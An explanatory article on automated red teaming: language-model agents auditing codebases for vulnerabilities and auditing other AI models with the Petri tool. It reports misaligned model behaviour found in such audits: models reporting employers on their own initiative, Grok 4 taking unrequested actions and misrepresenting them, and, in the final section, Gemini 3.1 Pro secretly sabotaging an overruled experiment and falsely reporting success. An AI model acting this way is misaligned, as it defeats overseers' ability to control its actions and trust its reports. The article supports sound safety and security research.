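# Automated red teaming: using language models to audit code and other AI models

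## What automated red teaming is

Automated red teaming is the use of language models to search for flaws in software and in other AI models. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text and code to produce both. An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can work through a task over many steps. Software companies and volunteer projects use agents to find security holes in source code. AI developers and government institutes use them to find harmful or deceptive behaviour in AI models, often before release. The main attraction is that an agent can read more code or hold more test conversations than human testers have time for.

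### Red teaming, benchmarking, penetration testing and auditing

The phrase "red team" comes from security practice, where a red team plays the attacker against its own side. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This definition is broad, and people use the term even more broadly. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed industry cases and research papers and found no settled account of what the term covers.

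*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team held long conversations with a chatbot while playing users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one, to find out whether its replies could hurt such a person. The team had no set of correct answers to judge the replies against, and was still writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

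Benchmarking does have something like an answer key. Testers give several models the same fixed set of questions and compare the scores, as other Microsoft teams do with Toxigen, a dataset about toxic language. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish benchmarking from red teaming because a benchmark can only measure kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of. Red teaming takes more human effort but can find new kinds of harm, which new benchmarks can then cover. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for AI evaluators, makes a similar distinction and excludes adversarial probing from its scope.

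In penetration testing, testers attack a system much as a real intruder would. According to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, they usually look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one. Microsoft's team did similar work on an AI video-processing service and found that an outdated component, not the AI model, could let an attacker's uploaded file reach internal resources.

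An audit is ordinarily a formal review of whether an organisation or system meets a standard. AI researchers use the word more loosely, for a systematic examination of one model or one body of code that produces findings other people can check. Such an audit can include red teaming, benchmarks and penetration tests. Anthropic, for example, ran auditing agents on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the results in the model's system card, the document that describes its tests and behaviour.

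### What a language model adds to older tools

Programmers automated the search for software flaws long before language models could help. A fuzzer feeds a program random inputs and watches for crashes. A static analyser checks code for known patterns of error without running it. Both are inexpensive and can run continuously, but a fuzzer finds only the flaws its inputs trigger, and a static analyser finds only those that match its rules.

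*A new breed of analyzers* (2025), by Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, describes problems that older tools had missed in this widely used program for transferring data. The curl team already ran strict compilers, several static analysers and a fuzzing service over its roughly 180,000 lines of C, and fixed every warning. In September 2025 a researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent the team a list of more than two hundred further potential problems, most of them found with an AI code analyser named ZeroPath. The list led to about 50 separate fixes. The rest were false positives, points on which the team disagreed, and many issues too small to bother with.

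Stenberg says the new tool found so much mainly because it read all the source code without building any of it. Conventional analysers need a working build, and curl has so many optional parts that nobody can build every combination. The tool also used knowledge from outside the code. It flagged one place where curl broke the rules of the telnet protocol and another where curl did not follow good practice for a file-transfer protocol. It also compared code with the programmers' comments beside it, though an out-of-date comment can mislead the tool.

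The drawback of this flexibility is that a language model's output may be only a plausible argument that a flaw exists. A fuzzer's crash comes with the input that caused it, so a programmer can check it by running the input again. Partly for this reason, developers often combine the methods. Andrew Carney, the manager of a US government contest for such systems, told Cybersecurity Dive that the finalists had used language models alongside traditional dynamic and static analysis.

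Audits of AI models changed in a similar way. Testers used to write their questions by hand or fill in templates. Now a language model can write the questions, and an agent can also choose each new message based on the target's last reply.

### The parts of an audit

Audits of code and audits of models have the same basic parts. The *target* is the codebase or model being examined. The *auditor* is the language model, usually run as an agent, that searches the target for flaws. It produces *candidate findings*, which are possible flaws that nobody has confirmed yet. The best way to check a finding in code is with a *proof of concept*, an input or small program that demonstrates the flaw when run. Findings about a model are usually checked by a *judge*, another model that reads the record of the test and scores what the target did. Finally, during *triage*, people decide whether the finding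 is real, how severe it is and what to do about it.

One of the curl findings is simple enough to describe in full. The developers had written in a comment above a function that callers could leave out a certain argument. However, the code wrote to that argument on every path, so a caller who left it out would crash the program. The target was curl's source code, and the auditor was the AI analyser, which cited the comment and the conflicting lines as evidence. A few lines of test code that called the function without the argument would have served as a proof of concept. At triage, the maintainers agreed that the comment and code conflicted but decided that the comment was wrong, so they corrected it and left the function as it was.

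Using Petri, its open-source tool for auditing models, Anthropic had an auditor place target models inside invented companies. Each target received a routine job, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and the files contained hidden evidence of wrongdoing. In some versions the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. A judge scored the transcripts so that researchers could find and read the most worrying ones. Some targets tried to report even the harmless acts. The researchers suspected that the models were following a familiar story about whistleblowers more than weighing any harm.

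A reviewer of these two examples has to settle whether a function crashes, which is a matter of fact, and whether a model *should* report its employer, which is a matter of policy. Anthropic's researchers had to argue for their policy that it is generally inappropriate for current models to report on their own initiative, because these models often see only part of a situation and misread what they do see.

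### Precision, recall and attack success rate

Suppose a model is known to have 20 distinct flaws. An auditor makes 50 attempts to expose them. The judge marks 10 attempts as successful, and human reviewers confirm 8 of those, each of which exposes a different flaw.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | confirmed findings ÷ reported findings | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| Recall | real flaws found ÷ all real flaws | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% |
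| Attack success rate | attempts judged successful ÷ all attempts | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |

Precision matters to the people who read the audit's reports, and recall matters to the people who rely on the target afterwards. An audit can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if a target has 20 flaws and the auditor reports only one, correctly, its precision is 100% and its recall is 5%.

Attack success rate is the easiest of these to misread because it depends on the attacker as well as the target. If the auditor in the example had found one reliable attack and repeated it 50 times, the rate would have approached 100%, while recall would have fallen to one flaw in 20. The judge's mistakes, such as the two false alarms above, also distort the rate. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) reports a rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout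 model, but that figure depends on the paper's attacks, goals and scoring as well as the model.

The term "true positive rate" can also mislead. In statistics it is another name for recall, but in reports about AI-discovered software flaws it usually means precision. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it gave a true positive rate of 94.2%, with 6,009 findings confirmed out of the 6,376 that outside security firms had reviewed. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the rate as a share of reviewed findings that includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers will not fix. Critics such as Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, use the term the same way. A reader trained in statistics could easily take 94.2% to mean that the models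 find nearly all the flaws, but nobody can calculate that share because the total number of flaws in the software is unknown.

### From 2022 to routine use

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) is an early paper that set the pattern for much of the later work. Perez and colleagues wanted to find offensive replies from a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model. Earlier studies had relied on people to write the test questions. Perez and colleagues had a second copy of Gopher write them, passed each question to the chatbot, and scored each reply with a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text. Of the half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

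The researchers then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the classifier rated a reply as offensive. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model kept the questions varied. With the weakest penalty, the share of questions that drew offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the model kept exploiting one weak spot. Perez and colleagues also noted that a biased question-writing model will neglect some topics, and that a flawed classifier will raise false alarms and miss real failures. They recommended that other classifiers or people check the replies it flagged.

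Manual red teaming continued alongside automated work. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks written by people. Microsoft's red team soon had too many products to test entirely by hand, so it built a software framework to automate part of the testing.

The landmark in automated red teaming of code was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams built systems to find, prove and patch flaws in open-source software. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025). The organisers planted flaws in real programs so they could measure recall properly, which is rarely possible elsewhere. In the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). They also found one real bug, in the database program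 SQLite3.

The final followed in August 2025. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that seven teams' systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws, a recall of 86%, up from 37% at the semifinal. They patched 43, which is 68% of the planted flaws and about 80% of those found, although DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified. Some press reports still give a discovery rate of 77% because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, but recall can't be calculated for these because the true total is unknown. The average cost was about $152 per task.

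Auditing agents for AI models also arrived in 2025. Anthropic used them on its Claude 4 models and Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute built evaluations for Sonnet 4.5 with an early version of Petri. That same year, a Google team sent curl what Stenberg describes as the project's first accurate security report that seemed to have come from AI.

By 2026 the practice was routine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme in which about 50 partner organisations used the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to search their own software. By November, Anthropic had separately disclosed 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects.

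### What scale leaves open

Large totals don't show how much ground an audit covered. The systems in DARPA's final analysed more than 54 million lines of code and still missed nine planted flaws, and the line count doesn't reveal which kinds of flaw each system could detect. Similarly, the half-million questions in the 2022 experiment may have covered little ground if they resembled one another.

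Another question is whether the findings are true. The 94.2% figure on Anthropic's dashboard applies only to findings that outside firms had reviewed, about one in six of the 37,966 candidates on the list. Whether the rest are as sound depends on how the reviewed ones were chosen.

The last question is who checks the auditor. In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, the chatbot, the model that generated the test questions and the classifier that scored the chatbot's replies were all versions of Gopher. If all three had shared a blind spot, the results would not have shown it.

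## How language models search a codebase for flaws

A serious flaw may lie in a few lines of a program with hundreds of thousands. No model can read that much code closely at once, so the organisations that run code audits split the work into stages, each passing written results to the next. Their names and number vary, but published accounts share most of the following stages.

| Stage | What it takes in | What it hands on |
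|---|---|---|
| Mapping the code | source code and documentation | a description of the program's parts, their purpose and the places where outside data enters |
| Choosing where to look | that description | a ranked list of files, or a queue of narrow tasks |
| Forming a suspicion | one file or task | a claim that particular lines contain a flaw |
| Running the program | the claim and a working copy of the program | a proof of concept, or a reason to revise or drop the claim |
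| Second check | candidate findings | the findings that survive, without duplicates |
| Human triage | the surviving findings | confirmed findings, each with a severity |
| Report | a confirmed finding | a private report to the maintainers, often with a suggested fix |

Two of the fullest accounts concern Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic did not release it to the public because the company did not yet have safeguards against misuse of the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. Instead, it gave the model to the partners in Project Glasswing, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was to let them fix flaws before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more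 organisations would join. In October the company began moving members into a broader programme for approved security professionals, which also offers newer models.

### Mapping the code and choosing where to look

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, first asked an ordinary coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a code repository. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), the agent produced findings but covered very little of the code. Such an agent pursues one idea at a time. When its context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, fills up, the software condenses earlier material and may lose findings. Cloudflare estimates that one session on a 100,000-line repository usefully examines perhaps 0.1% of the places an attacker might try.

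Its current harness therefore starts with an agent that reads the repository from the top down and hands each subsystem to a helper agent. Together they write an architecture document that explains how to build the program, where outside data comes in, and where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. Every later agent receives this document, so none has to work out the program's structure from scratch.

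GitHub's security research team calls this stage threat modelling. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes an agent that lists each component of a program, its entry points and what an ordinary user may do with it. The agent also records each component's purpose, because the same behaviour can be a flaw in one program and a feature in another. If a command-line tool is meant to run any script its user supplies, an attacker gains nothing by finding another way to make it run a script. GitHub found that a large share of the false alarms from conventional scanners came from ignoring a program's purpose.

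The next step is to divide up the search. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic asked the model to score every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. A file that only defines constants scores 1, while one that handles logins or raw data from the internet might score 5. Agents then start from different files, highest scores first, which makes them less likely to find the same flaw hundreds of times.

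Cloudflare's tasks are narrower, each pairing one kind of attack with one part of the code. About fifty agents typically work at once. They note areas they touched without examining thoroughly, and the harness puts those areas back in the queue. Cloudflare added this step because the model tended to drift towards kinds of attack that had already worked. A research system, *OpenAnt* (2026), uses conventional analysis to cut the code into units that are reachable from outside, then applies a language model.

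### Forming a suspicion and running the program

In *From AI Agents to RCE* (2026), Julien Lair, a researcher at the security company Quarkslab, describes the work that these agents take over. A security researcher may read code for days before a moment of suspicion that lasts seconds, such as noticing that the code checks a length in one place but not in another.

One of Mythos Preview's best-known findings began with a similar omission. The operating system OpenBSD tracks which ranges of data another computer has acknowledged receiving. Its code checked that the end of each range was plausible but did not check the start. This was normally harmless, but the model recognized that, combined with a second mistake in the same routine, it let a remote computer crash the machine. The flaw was 27 years old, and OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched it.

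In Anthropic's setup, the agent works inside a container, a sealed environment with no internet connection that holds the source code and a running copy of the program. The agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis, and runs the program to confirm or reject it, adding debugging code where useful. At the end, it either reports that it found no flaw or submits a bug report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce the problem.

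Cloudflare's agents follow a similar loop, and the company says that Mythos Preview completed it more often than earlier models. Other models found many of the same bugs but tended to stop after writing a thoughtful description, without establishing whether an attacker could exploit them. However, Mythos Preview sometimes refused to continue, and in one codebase it confirmed several serious memory flaws but declined to write a proof of concept. The lack of a proof of concept is therefore weak evidence that a suspected flaw isn't real.

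### What a crash can and cannot settle

Running the program is an especially good way to confirm memory errors. Programs in C and C++ manage the computer's memory directly, so a mistake can make them read or write outside the area set aside for a piece of data. AddressSanitizer, a conventional tool, checks for this as the program runs and stops the program when it happens. If a model's test input triggers the tool, the error exists, even if the model's explanation of it is poor. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 findings from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that all were real.

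Cloudflare, by contrast, saw more false positives in projects written in memory-unsafe languages such as C and C++. The results probably differ because the two companies counted at different stages. A model can suspect memory errors in many places in C code, so an audit that reports those suspicions without testing them will produce many false positives. Anthropic counted findings that had already caused a crash.

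A crash also doesn't show how much harm a flaw could do. In FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old memory error that Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard to turn into a working attack. In FreeBSD, another operating system, one flaw was more dangerous than it might have seemed from the source code alone, because a standard defence that might have been expected to make it unusable did not apply to that part of the code. Only an attempt to exploit the flaw in a test showed this.

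Logic flaws are harder to confirm. They occur when code departs from what its designers meant to allow. They involve no forbidden memory access, so AddressSanitizer has nothing to detect. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check does not work for these flaws.

GitHub found that in Outline, a program for sharing documents within a team, anyone with permission to edit a document could give a whole group administrator rights over it. GitHub's researchers confirmed this on a test installation, but to call it a flaw, they also needed evidence that Outline wasn't supposed to allow it. They found that evidence in the code, which required a stronger permission to add an individual user than to add a group. Outline's developers fixed the problem within three days.

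In another case, GitHub's agent noticed that a user with read-only access to a document could still make an editable copy of it. The access rules looked inconsistent, but the agent concluded that this was not a security flaw, because anyone who can read a document can copy its text into a new one. Running the program would have confirmed that such a user could make the copy, but it would not have helped decide whether that was a flaw.

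### Why a second check is needed

Even a very accurate tool will produce mostly false reports if real flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, 50 of them flawed, and a tool flags 95% of the flawed functions and 2% of the sound ones. It will flag about 48 flawed functions and about 2,000 sound ones, so about 98% of its reports will be false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
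| Flawed functions | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Sound functions | 1,999 | 97,951 | 99,950 |
| Total | 2,047 | 97,953 | 100,000 |

Of the roughly 2,050 reports, about 2,000 are false, and the precision is just over 2%. The 2% error rate sounds small, but it applies to nearly 100,000 sound functions, while the 95% success rate applies to only 50 flawed ones. In general,

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

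where *b* is the base rate, meaning the share of functions that are flawed, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false alarm rate, the share of sound functions that the tool flags. In this example *b* is 0.0005, *r* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.02.

The formula also shows that flagging fewer sound functions would raise precision much more than finding the remaining flaws. Finding all 50 flaws would raise precision only from 2.3% to 2.4%, while flagging 0.2% of the sound functions instead of 2% would raise it to about 19%.

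Security researchers knew of this problem long before language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a system that watches a small computer network for break-ins. It assumes a million log records a day, of which 20 come from real intrusions. For two-thirds of the alarms to be genuine, even a system that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one innocent record in 100,000. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate was the limiting factor for such systems, and he expected staff to start ignoring alarms if too many proved false.

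The tool's false alarm rate may be higher than 2%. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) tested a detector made of several language-model agents on 100 flawed pieces of code and 102 pieces that programmers had already fixed. The detector caught 82 of the flawed pieces but also flagged 86 of the fixed ones. The test was deliberately hard, because a fixed piece may differ from its flawed version by a single added check, and most functions in a real program look less like a known flaw.

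For *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues ran specialised language-model detectors, general coding agents and conventional analysers on 24 active open-source projects or modules. In a sample of 6,442 warnings, 5,896 (about 92%) were false. The exact figure may be off because an AI coding agent did most of the labelling and people checked only part of it. It also combines results from tools of very different quality.

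A second check can remove many of these errors. Suppose that a second agent reviews all 2,047 reports, keeps 90% of the real flaws and rejects 95% of the false ones. About 43 real flaws and 100 false reports remain, so precision rises from 2% to 30%, but the audit loses another five real flaws. A triage team would still need to reject most of the reports it received, but it would read 143 instead of 2,047.

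This calculation assumes that the second agent makes different mistakes from the first. An agent that misreads the code in the same way will approve the false report. Cloudflare's reviewing agent therefore has a different prompt and runs on a different model. It tries to disprove the finding and can't submit findings of its own. Cloudflare found that this works much better than telling one agent to be careful.

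After this review, Cloudflare merges findings that have the same underlying cause. It then checks whether an attacker could reach each flaw from outside the system. For a flaw in a shared library, a separate agent examines each program that uses the library and tries to trace a path from outside data to the faulty code. Cloudflare considers this check the most important stage. Its agents reason better when they consider separately whether the code is faulty and whether anyone can reach it.

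For its second, simpler check, Anthropic gives another copy of Mythos Preview the bug report and asks it to confirm that the bug is real and interesting, partly to filter out genuine flaws that affect almost nobody. *OpenAnt* has the reviewing model act as an attacker with limited powers, then tests the surviving findings by running them.

### Human triage and the report

GitHub used a language model to audit more than 40 repositories, most of them web applications with many users. The model first suggested 1,003 possible problems. A second task, which started without the first one's context, checked each suggestion and marked 139 as exploitable. Removing duplicates left 91, which GitHub's researchers checked by hand. They rejected 20 as false and 52 as too minor, and kept 19 to report.

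The model's second check removed most of the suggestions, but people still rejected nearly four-fifths of what remained. GitHub found that all 20 false reports cited code that existed and had sound evidence behind their arguments. The model had often missed a protection elsewhere, such as a defence built into web browsers or one of several layers of login checks.

An outside security firm or Anthropic's staff first reproduce the problem and reassess its severity. They then check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends findings directly to maintainers who have asked to receive them without waiting for this review.

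This human work is compatible with claims that models now find flaws "without human intervention". *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review whose authors include researchers at NIST, rates systems by how much of the task a person still has to do. A system reaches the second-highest level if it completes the task on a given target with no human help. Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the rating, because that check is how anyone learns whether the results are correct. By this standard, agents could find and validate flaws in real software on their own by August 2025, and about nine in ten or more of their findings proved correct.

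The last stage is the report. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to label AI-generated findings and to include a suggested patch when it has one. Before sending many findings to one project, Anthropic tries to agree with the maintainers on a pace they can sustain. Maintainers currently have 90 days before the details become public. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details with defenders after 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or as soon as a patch comes out.

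GitHub's researchers usually send reports from their own accounts so maintainers have a person to ask. One of the researchers, Peter Stöckli, told Zorz that every report includes a proof of concept and that the team helps develop and test the fix (*Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, 2026).

### How four organisations divide the work

Of the four organisations compared here, Anthropic gives the model the most freedom. It tells the model little more than to find a vulnerability, and the model decides what to read, run and test. For memory errors, a conventional tool is used to determine whether a reported error is real. People set up the container and review the results.

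Cloudflare puts much more structure around the same model. It warns that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and that it hedges many of its findings with words like "possibly" and "in theory". Cloudflare still tunes its harness to report too much, because it would rather discard false findings later than miss real ones. It relies on narrow tasks and the reviewing agent to keep the false findings manageable. Cloudflare also found that a few of the model's patches fixed the original bug but broke something else in the program.

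The French security company Synacktiv uses a conventional tool, CodeQL, to find candidate flaws. CodeQL turns source code into a database that a researcher can query. A text search for a function that runs system commands would also find comments and log messages that mention its name, whereas a CodeQL query finds only the places where the program calls it. CodeQL can also trace data from a *source*, where an attacker can supply input, to a *sink*, a sensitive operation such as a database query.

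Tellier and Vincent (2026), in *The Augmented Auditor*, explain why Synacktiv combines CodeQL with language models. CodeQL can search a large codebase and gives the same answer every time, but it may return hundreds of paths that someone must judge by hand. A language model can judge a path, but its context window holds only a few megabytes of code. In Synacktiv's pipeline, CodeQL therefore finds the paths, and a separate agent examines each one with the 25 lines on either side of the relevant code. Agents also write proofs of concept for the paths that look exploitable.

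CodeQL can only recognise a source or sink that somebody has described to it, so before the search begins, agents look for missing descriptions and write them. Synacktiv prefers this to asking a model to list every dangerous function in every library from memory. People can review, correct and reuse the written descriptions, whereas a model has to produce its list again in each session and may leave some functions out.

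The human auditor gets the CodeQL database, the new descriptions, a verdict with reasons for each path, and the proofs of concept. CodeQL leaves the model so little code to read that Synacktiv can run a fairly small open-weight model on its own machines, which costs about $2 to $15 per run and keeps clients' code inside the company.

This approach misses any flaw that has no path from a source to a sink, because such a flaw never becomes a candidate for the model to review. Many authorisation flaws are hard to express as such a path because the problem is a missing check.

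GitHub's *AI-supported vulnerability triage* describes audits in which CodeQL raised alerts and a language model checked them for common reasons an alert might be false. For example, a project may already ensure that only its maintainers can start an automated job. Programmers write such checks in so many ways that GitHub could not easily capture them in a CodeQL query, but the model could often recognise them. The model then wrote up the remaining alerts for a person to review. GitHub found about 30 real vulnerabilities this way, without having the model run any of the code.

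For its later audits, GitHub also let the model suggest the problems, because the team no longer wanted to limit itself to particular types of flaw. The model judged 139 of its suggestions exploitable, and the largest group, 38, were access-control problems. Stöckli thinks models are well suited to finding these flaws because the flaws often appear as inconsistencies, such as a check that protects several similar functions but is missing from one. There were few memory errors, partly because most of the programs were in languages that prevent them. GitHub also suspects that its method is worse than a fuzzer at finding them.

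The greater freedom makes the results less repeatable. GitHub warns that a second run on the same code can produce entirely different findings, and it recommends several runs, perhaps with different models. Stöckli told Zorz that older models needed more detailed prompts, but that too many instructions can now restrict a model's search. His team tests prompts against one another and removes any instruction that doesn't clearly help.

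## How one AI model audits another

A language model has no source code that specifies how it will behave, so auditors usually study it by sending it messages and reading its replies. The messages they send and how they interpret the replies depend on the aim of the audit.

When researchers are *exploring*, they put the target into many different situations to look for worrying behaviour they did not expect. When they are *searching for rule-breaking*, they start with a rule, such as that the target must not help write malware, and look for inputs that make the target break it. When they are *measuring*, they choose one behaviour, such as flattery, and estimate how often the target shows it.

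| Aim | What researchers fix in advance | What a successful audit produces |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | a varied set of scenarios | transcripts of worrying behaviour that people can read and follow up |
| Search for rule-breaking | a list of things the target must not say or do | inputs that make the target say or do them |
| Measurement | a definition of one behaviour | a repeatable estimate of how often it occurs |

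Suppose a target model refuses a request four times and agrees on the fifth, after the auditor has rephrased it each time. The transcript is worth reading if the goal is exploration, and the result counts as a success if the goal is search. It is hard to use for measurement, because the auditor changed the wording between attempts and stopped once the target agreed. If the target never agrees, exploration and search produce little, but a measured rate near zero is as useful as a high one.

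### How a Petri audit works

Anthropic designed Petri mainly for exploration. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the tool, follows one audit from start to finish in *Petri Concepts*, part of its documentation. The audit begins with a four-sentence seed instruction for the auditor to play a user who is near the start of a manic episode and doesn't realise it, and to see whether the target will support the user's irrational or destructive plans.

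The auditor writes everything not in the seed instruction, starting with the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) and then the user's first message. In the example, the user has been awake for two days, wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night, and asks for help planning the trip. The target receives the system prompt and the message but not the seed instruction or the auditor's plan.

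Some scenarios need tools, such as an email account or a folder of company documents. The auditor describes these tools to the target and makes up their results without running any program. When the target opens a file, for example, the auditor writes the file's contents. Researchers can therefore place a target inside an invented company without building any of the company's systems.

The two models then take turns. The auditor reads the target's latest reply and any tool calls it made, then decides what to do next, such as sending another message as the user, supplying a tool's result or adding a new tool. The conversation continues until the auditor ends it or it reaches a limit, 30 turns by default.

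The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point. This removes the later messages from the target's context but keeps them in the auditor's, so the auditor can use them to try a different approach. If the target urges the manic user to talk to someone they trust, the auditor might go back, leave out the savings and ask for ideas for a spontaneous road trip. Each new attempt creates a branch, and comparing branches helps show whether the target's caution is robust or depends on a particular wording.

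Rollback helps auditors find failures but makes the failures harder to count. Suppose a target supports a bad plan in 10% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an auditor that tries five times from the same point will see at least one failure in about 41% of its audits (1 − 0.9⁵). *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) switched rollback off to simplify measurement, so every transcript had a single branch. It also dropped 32 of Petri's seed instructions, some of which did not work without branches.

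When the conversation ends, the judge reads the whole transcript, with its messages numbered. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool comes with 38 dimensions to score, such as flattery, concerning behaviour and awareness of being tested. The judge scores each from 1 to 10 and writes a reason that cites particular messages. In the manic-episode example, a typical result might be 6 for unprompted flattery and 4 for concerning behaviour.

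The judge's context includes every branch, while the target's includes only the current one. A fair score must therefore depend on the information the target had at the time. If the rewritten request no longer mentions the savings, helping with a road trip is a less serious failure than it seems to a reader who has seen the first version.

The judge also scores the audit itself, including whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario, whether the conversation got stuck in a loop and how plausible the setting looked. Meridian Labs advises researchers to check these scores first, because a low score for flattery is uninformative if the auditor never played the manic user.

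People then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Anthropic found Petri most useful when researchers combined the scores with careful reading.

### The October 2025 pilot

For Petri's first release, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models. The scenarios covered deception, flattery, encouraging delusions, helping with harmful requests, resisting shutdown, seeking power, and following the letter of a task but not its spirit.

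In Anthropic's evaluation using Petri, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, narrowly below GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o had the highest scores, at about 0.42 to 0.44. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" and acknowledged that 111 scenarios were too few to explore many unusual situations, and that Sonnet 4.5's habit of speculating about whether it was in a test complicated the comparison. Anthropic had also made both Petri and Sonnet 4.5. It later handed Petri to Meridian Labs, partly so that people would see the results as neutral.

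The whistleblowing tests described earlier were part of this pilot. To find out what prompted the targets to report their employers, the researchers took one scenario, changed one feature at a time and ran each version on seven models.

The targets' freedom to act had the largest effect on whistleblowing. In the original version, the system prompt explicitly permitted them to act independently, and Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest whistleblowing score, at about 0.8. GPT-5 scored about 0.25, but its score fell below 0.05 when the researchers removed that permission. Scores also fell, but by smaller and less consistent amounts, when the company's leaders were not complicit or when the "wrongdoing" was harmless. A company that never gives its agents such broad permission should therefore expect far fewer reports than one would predict from the original scores.

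### Why 1,086 scores are mainly useful for comparison

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seed instructions to the original 111. The new ones covered situations such as models colluding, or a model learning private information that could clear someone of blame. The researchers tried rough drafts on a few models, read the transcripts, and revised the instructions. They sometimes included older models that misbehave more readily. If even those models behave well, the scenario may not provoke the behaviour being tested at all. The researchers also rewrote older scenarios to look less like tests.

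In the new comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 served as auditors, and each ran all 181 seed instructions once on every target. That produced 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then served as judges, and each scored every transcript once, which gave 1,086 scores per target.

The figure of 1,086 is higher than the number of independent observations of the target. Three judges who read the same transcript can offset one another's quirks, but they add no new evidence about what the target did. The two auditors also worked from the same seed instructions, so 181 is a better guide to how many different situations the audit tried.

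Anthropic says the scores are meaningful mainly relative to one another, because their absolute size depends on how many scenarios could bring out a given behaviour. Suppose 20 of the 181 scenarios tempt a target to deceive its user, and it does so in 10 of them. Its deception rate is 10 ÷ 181, or about 6%. If the researchers replace 40 unrelated scenarios with 40 more that are equally tempting, the same target will deceive the user in 30 scenarios, and its rate will rise to about 17%. Neither figure measures how often it would deceive people in ordinary use.

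A second target that gives in half as often would score about 3% on the original set and 8% on the new one, so both sets give the same comparison between the two targets. But comparisons also depend on the choice of scenarios. If one model tends to deceive users about money and another about its own mistakes, adding scenarios about money will make the first look worse.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 roughly tied for the best overall results. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. The researchers read its transcripts and found that it repeatedly took actions nobody had requested, then misrepresented them when questioned. They could not have learned this from a deception score alone. By default, Anthropic ran its own and OpenAI's models without extended reasoning, hoping to see more varied behaviour. The ranking might be different with reasoning switched on.

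### From a worrying transcript to a rough frequency

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to try many simulated deployments, then read the transcripts by hand and picked out the most striking cases. To find out how often the behavior occurred, they ran each chosen scenario 20 times per model.

In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent at an AI laboratory, where the project leader has overruled its objection to an experiment on a model's ability to describe its own states. In the transcript the researchers highlighted, Gemini swapped a file so that the training run would finish without making the intended change, then reported that the run had completed normally. It admitted the swap only after the project leader asked direct questions.

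Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and did so secretly in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs, but many interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, acted without permission in 13 runs but told the team each time.

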